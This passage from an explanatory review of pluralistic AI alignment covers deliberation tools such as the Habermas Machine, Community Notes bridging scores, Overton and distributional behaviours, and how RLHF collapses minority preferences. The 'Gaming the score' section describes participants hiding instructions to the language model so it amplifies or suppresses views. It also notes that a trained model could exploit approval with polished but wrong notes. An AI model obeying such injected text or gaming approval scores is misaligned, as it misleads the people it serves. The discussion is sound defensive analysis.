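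Every version except the plain average has a problem, because who looks worst off depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of anyone's scores, so adding 3 to all of the first person's scores would fit the data equally well. Draft A would then have 5 and 6, draft B would have 6.5 and 3.5, and A would win even if only the lowest score counted.

In the main tests, the software wrote 16 drafts and kept the one with the highest average. More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the result to what the same language model wrote with only a prompt. Members of a group started on different sides on about half of the questions, and in 40.8% of those cases everyone at least somewhat agreed with one of the drafts. Changing the welfare function did not reliably change either the average agreement or the lowest agreement in the group.

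Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the drafts reflected the group or were just agreeable in general by secretly leaving some people's opinions out of the input. Those people agreed with the resulting drafts 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of quality barely differed. So the drafts depended on whose opinions went in, though the effect was modest.

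### A simulated election

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine keeps the personal predictions but replaces the welfare function with a vote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion.
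2. A language model drafts many group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a few.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. The members write critiques of the winner, the software produces revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

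The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements. A statement that beats all the others head to head wins, but sometimes no statement does. Suppose four people rank three statements P, Q, R, three rank them Q, R, P, and two rank them R, P, Q. P beats Q by 6 to 3, Q beats R by 7 to 2, and R beats P by 5 to 4. When three statements form a cycle like this, the method disregards the narrowest majority, which here is R's over P, so P wins. Near-copies of a statement also can't split its vote, which is useful when a language model may write the same compromise several times.

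In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that they moved to rankings to avoid comparing how strongly different people feel and to avoid rewarding exaggeration. They also report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the groups' approval of the statements.

To compare the software with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. These volunteers were briefly trained and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the software's statement 56% of the time. The software's statements were longer, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including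 the minority's. The software therefore had a small advantage over these volunteers, but professional mediators might do better.

The critiques helped. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. This could be because people favour a text they have worked on, so another experiment included revised statements from software that hadn't seen the critiques, and groups ranked those lower.

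Tessler and colleagues measured how divided a group was by the gap between the share that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed. An 80/20 split gives 60 points and an even split gives 0. Groups moved closer together after using the Habermas Machine, but not after only reading each other's opinions. Support for the majority position also rose, so part of the reduced division came from people in the minority changing their minds. They may have heard better arguments or given in to a fluent statement of the majority's view, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

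Both systems choose between finished drafts and need the written opinions of the people involved each time. A chatbot answering a stranger doesn't have those opinions, so it would need to have learned in advance what kinds of answers people with different views accept.

### The bridging score in Community Notes

The largest source of data for learning to predict approval across groups is Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes, and others rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its bridging score is high enough, and the score is higher when people who have disagreed in the past approve of the note.

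*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) explains that the algorithm uses the matrix factorization formula that predicts missing votes. A note's score is its general appeal, $i_n$, which is the part of its ratings that the raters' generosity and viewpoints can't explain.

In this invented example, four people rate two notes. For simplicity, the mean and everyone's generosity are zero, and the algorithm has already learned the raters' viewpoints from earlier ratings.

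| Rater | Viewpoint | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approvals | | **3** | 2 |
| Score $i_n$ | | 0.50 | **0.67** |

The predicted rating is $i_n + f_n$ for A, B and C, and $i_n - f_n$ for D, where $f_n$ is the note's viewpoint. The best fit matches the average rating on each side. For Note 1, $i_n + f_n = 1$ and $i_n - f_n = 0$, so $i_n$ and $f_n$ are both 0.5. For Note 2, $i_n + f_n = 1/3$ and $i_n - f_n = 1$, so $i_n$ is 0.67 and $f_n$ is -0.33. Note 2 has fewer approvals but a higher $i_n$ because it has some support on both sides.

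In this simple case, the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so each side counts equally regardless of its size. Group-aware consensus is stricter and would give Note 1 a score of zero because nobody on D's side approved it.

The real algorithm also penalises large scores, and this affects notes with few ratings most. If viewpoint plays no part and $n$ people give an average rating of $\bar r$, the score is

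$$i_n = \frac{n\,\bar r}{n + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 2$, a note that everyone finds helpful scores 0.5 after two ratings and 0.9 after 18. This is sensible caution for deciding what to publish. But a reward model trained directly on the scores would partly learn which notes attract a lot of raters.

### From a score to a training reward

To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a new note. Those predicted ratings would go into the formula to estimate $i_n$, and training would make the note-writing model more likely to produce notes with high estimates.

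X has since tried something close to this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes notes with two models, one of them a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data. In four weeks in June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X then showed to everyone, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

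These figures are impressive for the system, but they don't show whether the training worked. Other components choose posts that are likely to receive a successful note, reject weak drafts and, after as few as three ratings, delete notes that look likely to fail. Early deletion alone would save many ratings. Miller and colleagues say that the training draws on what people previously found helpful, but they don't specify the reward or say whether they used reinforcement learning. On a random 10% of posts, the system could submit a note by the ordinary Grok model alongside one by the specially trained model. Comparing the two would be a good test of the training, but Miller and colleagues don't report the comparison.

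X has also sought feedback beyond ratings. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), X began letting its top contributors start notes that an AI drafts. Keith Coleman of Community Notes described this as a way to achieve "continuous learning from community feedback".

The benefit of training a reward model should be judged by how much it improves on a well-designed prompt. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a note-writing system on X for three months without training a model on ratings. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. When the same people had rated every note on a post, the system's notes averaged a bridging score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes.

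Li and Bakker conclude that raters across the political spectrum scored the system's notes higher than human notes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference was about 10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning raters. A note can therefore get a higher average score with little gain from one side, which a bridging score is meant to discourage.

### Several statements instead of one

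*Generative Social Choice* uses a language model to produce a short list of statements, so that each sizeable group gets one that expresses its view. It does not look for a single text that everyone accepts. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

The software first looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate highly, by maximising the 20th-highest predicted rating. It assigns the statement to the 20 people who like it most, removes them, and repeats the process with the remaining 80. If the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement, the resulting list has a property called balanced justified representation. For example, if any 20 people would all rate the same statement at least 6 out of 7, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate 6 or higher.

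If 60 of the 100 participants hold one view and 40 hold the opposite view, a single consensus statement has to disappoint one side or avoid the question. In a list of five statements, the 60 are entitled to three and the 40 to two.

The researchers tried this with the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy, then asked 100 different people how well the five resulting statements represented them. They matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented. The result is striking for such a divisive subject, although people may find it easier to recognise their view in one of five statements than to accept a single statement written for everybody.

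A developer learns much more about public opinion from a list of five statements than from one, but the list alone doesn't provide a training reward. A reward model has to score one of two responses higher, and different statements may favour different responses.

### Bland statements and missing minorities

A model rewarded for approval across groups could avoid offending anyone by saying very little. Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only to raise its predicted bridging score would adopt a safe, bland style, and they suggest also rewarding notes for novelty. Tessler and colleagues found that the statements their software wrote for groups of five were informative, but they warn that larger groups could push it towards short, empty ones.

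They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The software would write a statement of common ground for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until one remained. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But if 10% of residents hold a minority view and sit at random, each table will have only one of them on average. Their view could disappear at the first stage, before anyone can see that 100 people share it.

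Minority views can disappear even from a detailed statement. In a randomly chosen example from Bakker and colleagues, two people thought current speed limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The statement begins "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate" and then recommends educating drivers about fuel efficiency and pollution. It mentions the third person's concern about pollution but omits their proposal to lower the limits. The researchers warn that someone could present such a text as unanimous.

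The Habermas Machine did better on this point. Its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and after the critiques it gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. This protection depends on people getting a chance to object and on accurate predictions. Tessler and colleagues point out that a reward model may mispredict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

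Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* cites an argument by Volpe (2025) that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, never said that deliberation should be steered toward consensus. This is a serious objection to replacing public debate with generated statements. It is a weaker objection to using approval to choose between a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot has to answer somehow and users can still disagree.

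### Gaming the score

A bridging score is harder to manipulate than a vote count because a high score requires approval from both sides, but people can pretend to be on the other side. In the example above, suppose B and C spend months rating notes as D would, until the algorithm places them at -1, and then rate Note 1 as helpful. Approval is now 100% on one side and 67% on the other, so the note's score is 0.83 instead of 0.50, even though its ratings are the same. The scheme takes patience because B and C must first help notes they oppose. X also publishes the algorithm and its data, so outsiders can search for accounts that suddenly switch sides. However, a model trained before anyone noticed would still have learned from the false ratings.

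In systems that read written opinions, participants can hide instructions to the language model in their contributions, for example to amplify one view or suppress another. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* simulates this attack. How well it works depends on the balance of opinion in the group and on the rhetoric used.

The trained model could also exploit the score without anyone intending it. If raters can't easily check a claim, a polished, neutral-sounding note may win approval from both sides even if it's wrong. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack each note and another defend it, so that raters see possible flaws before they judge.

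### From statements to chatbot answers

People may approve of a statement because it represents their group, or of a note because it corrects a false post. A user who asks a chatbot about abortion wants something else, so approval of the first two may not predict approval of the answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, studied such answers directly. They took 200 questions on 20 divisive US issues from Reddit and collected eight responses to each. Then 7,434 people stated their own position on four of the issues and rated one response for each. The ratings run from 0 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval, with 0.5 as neutral. These are the averages for responses by OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

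| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People approved of a balanced answer almost as much as one that took their side, and gave low approval to answers that took the other side. On these figures, even a plain average of approval across the whole public would favour the balanced answer over the conservative one unless conservatives made up more than 78% of the public. Majority labels could still favour the one-sided answer, because each side rates its own slightly higher and the labels don't record how much the other side dislikes it.

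This is good evidence that approval across groups is possible for chatbot answers and that a reward model could have something to learn. The approval was modest, though. On every issue, some type of response averaged above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to neutral than to "agree", which counts as 0.75. Some cases were also harder than these averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for conservative ones. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

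Stray and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings. Their participants judged answers to other people's questions, and approval was lower when the question was politically charged. Users who ask such questions themselves may be less patient with a balanced answer than the participants were.

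## What should a model do when the public is split?

A balanced answer is only one way for a chatbot to respond to a divided public. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of behaviour. Overton behaviour means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable behaviour means answering from a particular perspective on request. Distributional behaviour means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

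### One question, three behaviours

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of research published up to October 2026, illustrates the three behaviours with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented population, 50% want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

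| Behaviour | What the model does | What people's opinions must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions in one answer | A list of the positions that people support |
| Steerable | Puts access for people with limited mobility first, if the user asks for that | Judgments tied to that perspective |
| Distributional | Argues for broad expansion in 50% of its answers, exemptions in 30% and current access in 20% | Each position's share of a defined population |

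Votes on statements nearly supply the list of positions a model needs for Overton behaviour, because each opinion group in a vote matrix suggests one. The developer still has to decide how much support a position needs to be included. Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping people's answers to a question, then polling people on which groups of answers are reasonable.

A developer needs more than vote or rating totals to train a steerable model. To train it to answer as people with limited mobility would, the developer needs to know which votes or ratings came from them. The developer could instead train it to put their access first, using judgments of whether a response follows from that priority. Anyone who understands the priority can make these judgments. The two sets of data can differ because people with limited mobility may disagree among themselves about car-free streets.

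For distributional behaviour, the shares themselves are the training target. If $P(y)$ is the share of people who choose answer $y$ and $Q(y)$ is the model's probability of giving it, training minimises

$$-\sum_y P(y) \ln Q(y)$$

This loss is lowest when $Q$ equals $P$. For shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a model that matches them exactly has a loss of 1.03, while one that argues for broad expansion 98% of the time and for each alternative 1% of the time has a loss of 2.31. The shares can come directly from polls or from a reward model that preserves them.

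### Measuring success

Wu and Bodhwani measure Overton behaviour with two fractions. Coverage is the share of people's positions that the response includes, and validity is the share of the response's positions that people hold. Suppose a response presents broad expansion, current access and a ban on all private cars, and nobody wants the ban. The response covers two of the three positions people hold, and two of its own three positions are valid, so both fractions are 2/3. Without validity, a model could raise its score by listing every position it can generate.

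Steering works if the instruction brings the model closer to the people or values it names. Suppose 60% of a group favours exemptions. A model supports exemptions in 50% of its answers by default and in 95% when asked to answer as a member of the group. The instruction moved the model in the right direction, but so far that it stereotypes the group, and the gap between them grew from 10 percentage points to 35.

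A common measure for distributional behaviour is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people choose three answers in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking rare answers separately. Shares are harder to compare when answers are open-ended. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* instead maps the range of human responses and checks which parts of it a model's outputs reach.

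### Whose opinions define success?

All of these measures depend on the people chosen for comparison. Wu and Bodhwani show how a model can match a whole population and misrepresent every group in it. Two groups of equal size choose between two options, and the model predicts their preferences in reverse:

| | Share choosing option A | Model's prediction | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
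| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The errors cancel only because the groups are the same size. If group 1 made up 70% of the population, 62% of people would choose option A, but the model would predict 38%. Even a developer who cares only about the total should check the predictions for each group, because the mix of people may change.

Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both a behaviour and a human population to compare it with. Some papers covered several combinations of behaviour and population, so there were 38 combinations in total, with 18 for distributional behaviour, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. All four Overton cases treated their population as a whole, which could still mean a sample from a single country. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible paper that measured coverage separately for different countries or demographic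 groups. They caution that the counts describe their own selection of papers, not the whole field.

### How well do models do?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of Overton behaviour. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the US and gave each three of 60 contested questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' responses represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A clustering method adapted from Polis then grouped participants by viewpoint. A response counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint rated the response at least 4 out of 5 on average.

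On average, the models covered 35 to 41% of viewpoints. Only 69% of viewpoints were covered by at least one of the eight models. Coverage depends on whether common viewpoints count for more. On a question about gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that covered two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 0.33 if viewpoints count equally and 0.66 if they count by size.

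The models' average score, weighted by group size, was 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, so the models often failed to satisfy that group too.

These scores are rough for small viewpoints. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint with 5% support has about three supporters, and one person's rating can decide whether it counts as covered. A perfect score may also be impossible, because someone whose view gets one paragraph in six may not feel "mostly represented". *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that studies of coverage don't discuss which topics the models leave out. Two models with the same score could omit very different views.

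Coverage also differs from neutrality, since a centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting most positions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to be those that had looked more politically slanted in an earlier study. With only seven models compared, the correlation of -0.41 could easily be due to chance.

Training can raise coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded models for matching a list of perspectives on each situation, with a smaller reward for keeping the perspectives distinct. On an adapted version of the same benchmark, with an AI judge, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 when prompted for several perspectives and 0.428 after training. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 with a prompt. Without the reward for distinctness, responses kept getting longer,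 which raised coverage without adding new views.

For a public consultation, the method has two gaps. A language model wrote the listed perspectives and people only reviewed them, so a developer would need to replace them with participants' own views. The reward also doesn't penalize distinct views that nobody holds, so it encourages a model to cover more views whether or not they are real.

Steering a model toward particular values works only partly. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, asked models to express values such as benevolence at a chosen strength. They also gave models profiles of people's values and tested how well the models then predicted answers to US opinion surveys. In the religion category, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, which was among the larger gains.

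*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on distributional training. Jo trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 to match the share of Americans who chose each answer to political survey questions. Jo measured the gap between the model's answers and the public's with Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to make the two distributions match. The average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones, so most of the improvement carried over.

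Training on one topic nearly always improved answers on others, especially when the topics were related. For example, training on politics clearly improved answers about trust in institutions. This is encouraging for consultations, which can ask about only a few of the subjects that users will raise.

Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo also trained a model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books, but the total variation distance on new questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The model trained on surveys became less accurate on a test of general knowledge, while the model trained on *Family Feud* improved on that test but began to tell jokes without punchlines. These side effects might be smaller in a larger model, but they are a good reason to test unrelated abilities after distributional training.

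An earlier system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), attempted all three behaviours. It combined a main language model with six smaller "community" models, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each community model commented on the user's question. For Overton behaviour, the main model summarised all the comments. For steerable behaviour, it picked the comment that best fitted the requested perspective and based its answer on it. For distributional behaviour, it calculated answer probabilities from each comment separately, and the system averaged them, weighted by each community's share of the population.

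The system improved coverage of values by an average of 68.5%. The gains in steering were sometimes small. With ChatGPT as the main model, the system matched a demographic group's most common survey answer 56.4% of the time, up from 53.1%. Jo objects that the design assumes each community model represents its population well, which is hard to check. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, a later version of the system scored 0.389 for coverage, less than GPT-5.4 with a prompt. Adding community models may therefore be unnecessary for Overton behaviour, but it is still a simple way to add a perspective that the main model lacks.

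Ordinary training already pushes models towards Overton behaviour. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that this training makes answers longer, so that one answer contains information that the untrained model would have spread across several.

### Matching the behaviour to the split

None of these results shows which behaviour suits which kind of disagreement, so the pairings below are based mainly on argument. A single topic can contain every kind of split, as these invented examples about car-free streets show.

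| Kind of split | Example | Suggested behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Near-agreement | Should ambulances have access? | Give the shared answer |
| Split by country | Is it rude to cycle through a pedestrian street? | Steerable, by stated country |
| Even split over values | Do quieter streets matter more than convenience? | Overton |
| Small group with much at stake | Should disabled residents be able to park at home? | Overton, always including the group's view |
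| Matter of fact | Did the last scheme reduce air pollution? | Follow the evidence |

When nearly everyone agrees, listing positions would exaggerate the dispute and waste the user's time. But nearly everyone can be wrong, so Sorensen and colleagues go too far in counting an answer as "correct" if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds agree with it. Their condition about backgrounds is still important, because if 95% of people agree, the other 5% could be scattered individuals or an entire religious minority. In the second case, the model should mention the objection.

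A split by country is the best case for steering, because users who ask about manners or local rules usually want the answer for where they are. But steering by country makes sense only if the countries differ substantially. If 90% of people in one country and 20% in another find cycling there rude, and the countries are the same size, the difference between countries accounts for about half of the variance. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it accounts for only 4%, and an answer for "people in your country" would be mostly stereotype. In that case the model should present both views in both countries. It should also rely on the country the user names rather than guess from their language, since someone who writes in Spanish could live in Madrid, Lima or Chicago.

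When the public is evenly split over values, Overton behaviour lets users see the arguments and decide for themselves. The approval ratings collected by Stray and colleagues also suggest that both sides accept such answers fairly well. But these answers are less useful to people who need a decision, such as a city official who asks for a one-line recommendation and gets three paragraphs of positions. Steering can help, because the official can say what matters most to the city and ask what follows.

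Steering a model on users' values risks making it tell people what they already believe. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the range of opinions in Reddit discussions, and found that the answers covered less of that range when the user revealed a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can therefore represent every view across its users as a whole while showing each user only their own. A sensible rule is for the model to follow a perspective when the user asks for it, but not merely because the user has mentioned an opinion.

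Small groups with much at stake do worst when answers follow population shares. Suppose 4% of people need to park at home because of a disability, and theirs is one of four positions on parking. A distributional model's answers would support that position 1 time in 25. If the answers always omitted it, a coverage score weighted by group size would fall by 0.04, and an unweighted score by 0.25. The unweighted score is the better training target here.

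It is hard to decide which groups qualify. Votes don't record what people stand to lose, and drivers who just dislike walking could also say they have a lot at stake. A developer could ask participants how a decision would affect them and require a concrete reason, but someone would still have to judge the reasons. Including a group's view in an answer also doesn't protect the group if the model then recommends ignoring that view.

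Votes cannot settle a question of fact. A poll can show that 55% of residents think pollution fell, but only air measurements can show whether it did. Training on the poll would teach the model to repeat popular mistakes, and presenting both beliefs as equally well supported would create a false balance. The main objection is that someone has to decide when the evidence is conclusive, and people who distrust that judge will see the answer as partisan. Where the evidence is incomplete, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Many disputes also mix facts with values. If measurements show that pollution fell by a tenth, a model can say so firmly and still present several views on whether the reduction was worth the longer journeys.

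### Should a chatbot answer in population shares?

None of the five pairings uses distributional behaviour, because sampling answers in population shares gives each user an arbitrary one. One user in five who asks about car-free streets would get the case for current access, for no reason connected with their question or their needs. The chance that two users would get different positions is

$$1 - (0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.62$$

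so the same person could easily get conflicting advice by asking twice. Wu and Bodhwani likewise note that matching a population doesn't guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user. Sorensen and colleagues add that a distributional model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless the developer excludes them.

The best argument for sampling is that it avoids uniformity. If millions of people ask for a short answer and the model always gives the most common view, 20% or even 49% of the public never hears its own. Sampling gives every position some exposure. This is a reasonable defence for low-stakes requests with room for only one answer, such as a suggestion for a baby's name or the ending of a story. On a political question, the model can instead tell every user that about half of residents want broad expansion, three in ten want exemptions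 and two in ten want no change. This includes every position and gives all users the same information.

Distributional behaviour is more useful when the population is the subject, for example when a researcher tests a questionnaire before sending it to real people. The user then wants to know how answers vary, which a model that always gave the majority's answer wouldn't show. Even then, the result depends on which population is chosen, and choosing among the three behaviours is itself a collective decision that can't be settled from the opinion data.

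## Why must one deployed model settle disagreement that its reward model keeps?

A set of reward models can record that 60% of people prefer response X and 40% prefer response Y. A user who asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy still gets one response. The argument that something has to settle the disagreement takes three steps:

1. A reward model can hold many scores for the same response, such as one for each person or group.
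2. For each prompt, the policy gives every possible response a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Making X more likely makes something else less likely.
3. Some procedure therefore has to turn the many scores into one set of probabilities. Any such procedure is an aggregation rule, even if it's an average that nobody chose on purpose.

A deployed model can't avoid settling disagreement by declining to answer, because a refusal is also a response. Leaving the choice to chance doesn't avoid it either, because the developer has to set the odds. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) therefore treats a language model as a voting rule that outputs a set of probabilities. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose a separate reward model for each group, but they acknowledge that this isn't enough, since they still aim for one policy for everybody.

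### How training sharpens a split

Even if a reward model reproduces the 60/40 split perfectly, the policy usually won't. Standard training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

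Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. (In the discussion of intensity, $\beta$ stood for how consistently people choose.) Dividing the formula for X by the formula for Y gives the odds:

$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The fitted gap $\Delta$ is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$, so the last factor is $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy is equally likely to give X or Y, the trained model's odds match the public's 1.5 to 1 when the penalty $\beta$ is 1. A penalty of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1.

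| Public split | X's share at $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 0.5$ | At $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75/25 | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

With no penalty, the policy always gives X, even if only 51% of people prefer it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, for the same reason, small errors in a reward model can become large ones in the policy.

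Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They cite Santurkar and others, who found that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. A weak penalty may cause this, but Xiao and colleagues focus on bias in the reference policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer X, but the reference policy gives X 20% of the time and Y 80%. The trained policy then gives X 27% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 94% at $\beta = 0.1$, rather than 60%.

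For individual texts, the reference policy is usually far more lopsided than that. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Meta's Llama 2, the reference policy nearly always gave one response almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. Differences in length may be part of the reason. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so if each extra token has a probability of 0.5, ten more tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely. The imbalance is probably smaller between kinds of response, such as all balanced summaries and all one-sided ones, because each kind includes many texts.

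Their remedy replaces the penalty with a reward for variety, which makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and removes the reference policy from the formula. The first version made a small model, OPT-1.3B, write very unnatural text, so they applied the change only to responses that the reference policy finds reasonably likely. The mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's (0 is a perfect match) then fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2. A large mismatch remains, and the test didn't check whether the reward model matched people. Reproducing the public's odds is also an aggregation rule, and a developer would have to defend it against the alternatives.

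### One disagreement under several rules

We can compare rules using the earlier example, in which each of the 60 supporters of X gains 1 unit of satisfaction from X, and each of the 40 supporters of Y gains 3 units from Y. Nobody gains anything from the response they don't support.

| Rule | How often the policy gives X |
|---|---|
| Highest average satisfaction | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | 75% |
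| Pick a participant at random and follow their choice | 60% |
| Standard training, equal reference odds, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98% |

In the third row, if the policy gives X with probability $p$, supporters of X gain $p$ on average and supporters of Y gain $3(1-p)$. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $p = 0.75$. Supporters of Y care more but get their favourite less often, because a smaller probability of getting it gives them the same average gain. Group sizes don't affect the result, so it would be the same if Y had a single supporter. Like the welfare functions that Bakker and colleagues used, the rule also depends on where each group's scale starts.

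Chakraborty and colleagues chose this rule because of an impossibility theorem about training with a single reward model. They measure how much worse a group does under the shared model than under one trained for that group alone, and prove a lower bound on this gap. The bound is higher for groups that have more distinctive preferences or supply less of the data, and when the penalty is weaker. The theorem is a good argument against ignoring small groups, but the gap isn't specific to single reward models. If two groups' ideal policies differ, no shared policy can match both, whatever rule produces it.

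The max-min method sorts people into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and at every step improves the policy for whichever group is worst off. In a test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so one kind of review suited everyone.

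A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate people with two sets of preferences. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. With the same groups and imbalance, the policy trained on a single reward beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min policy's win rates were 58% and 60%. The comparison used only 50 prompts, so the minority's 15-point gain amounts to seven or eight prompts. GPT-4 also judged the results, and it can't have treated the two groups' preferences as exact opposites, because max-min's two win rates would then add up to about 100%.

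Voting rules avoid comparing satisfaction between people, but they can give different results once there are three responses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank options A, B and C from best to worst. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

- Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, picks C by 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.
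- Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs picks B. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8, and the rule breaks this cycle as the Schulze method does, by ignoring the narrowest result.

Nash learning, which has the best guarantee against distortion, aims for a mix of responses called a maximal lottery. Here the lottery gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. With only X and Y, it always gives X, because a maximal lottery always gives a response that beats all the others if there is one. A developer who wants the 40 people to get their favourite some of the time needs a different lottery, such as one that gives a randomly chosen participant's favourite.

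### Which conditions standard training breaks

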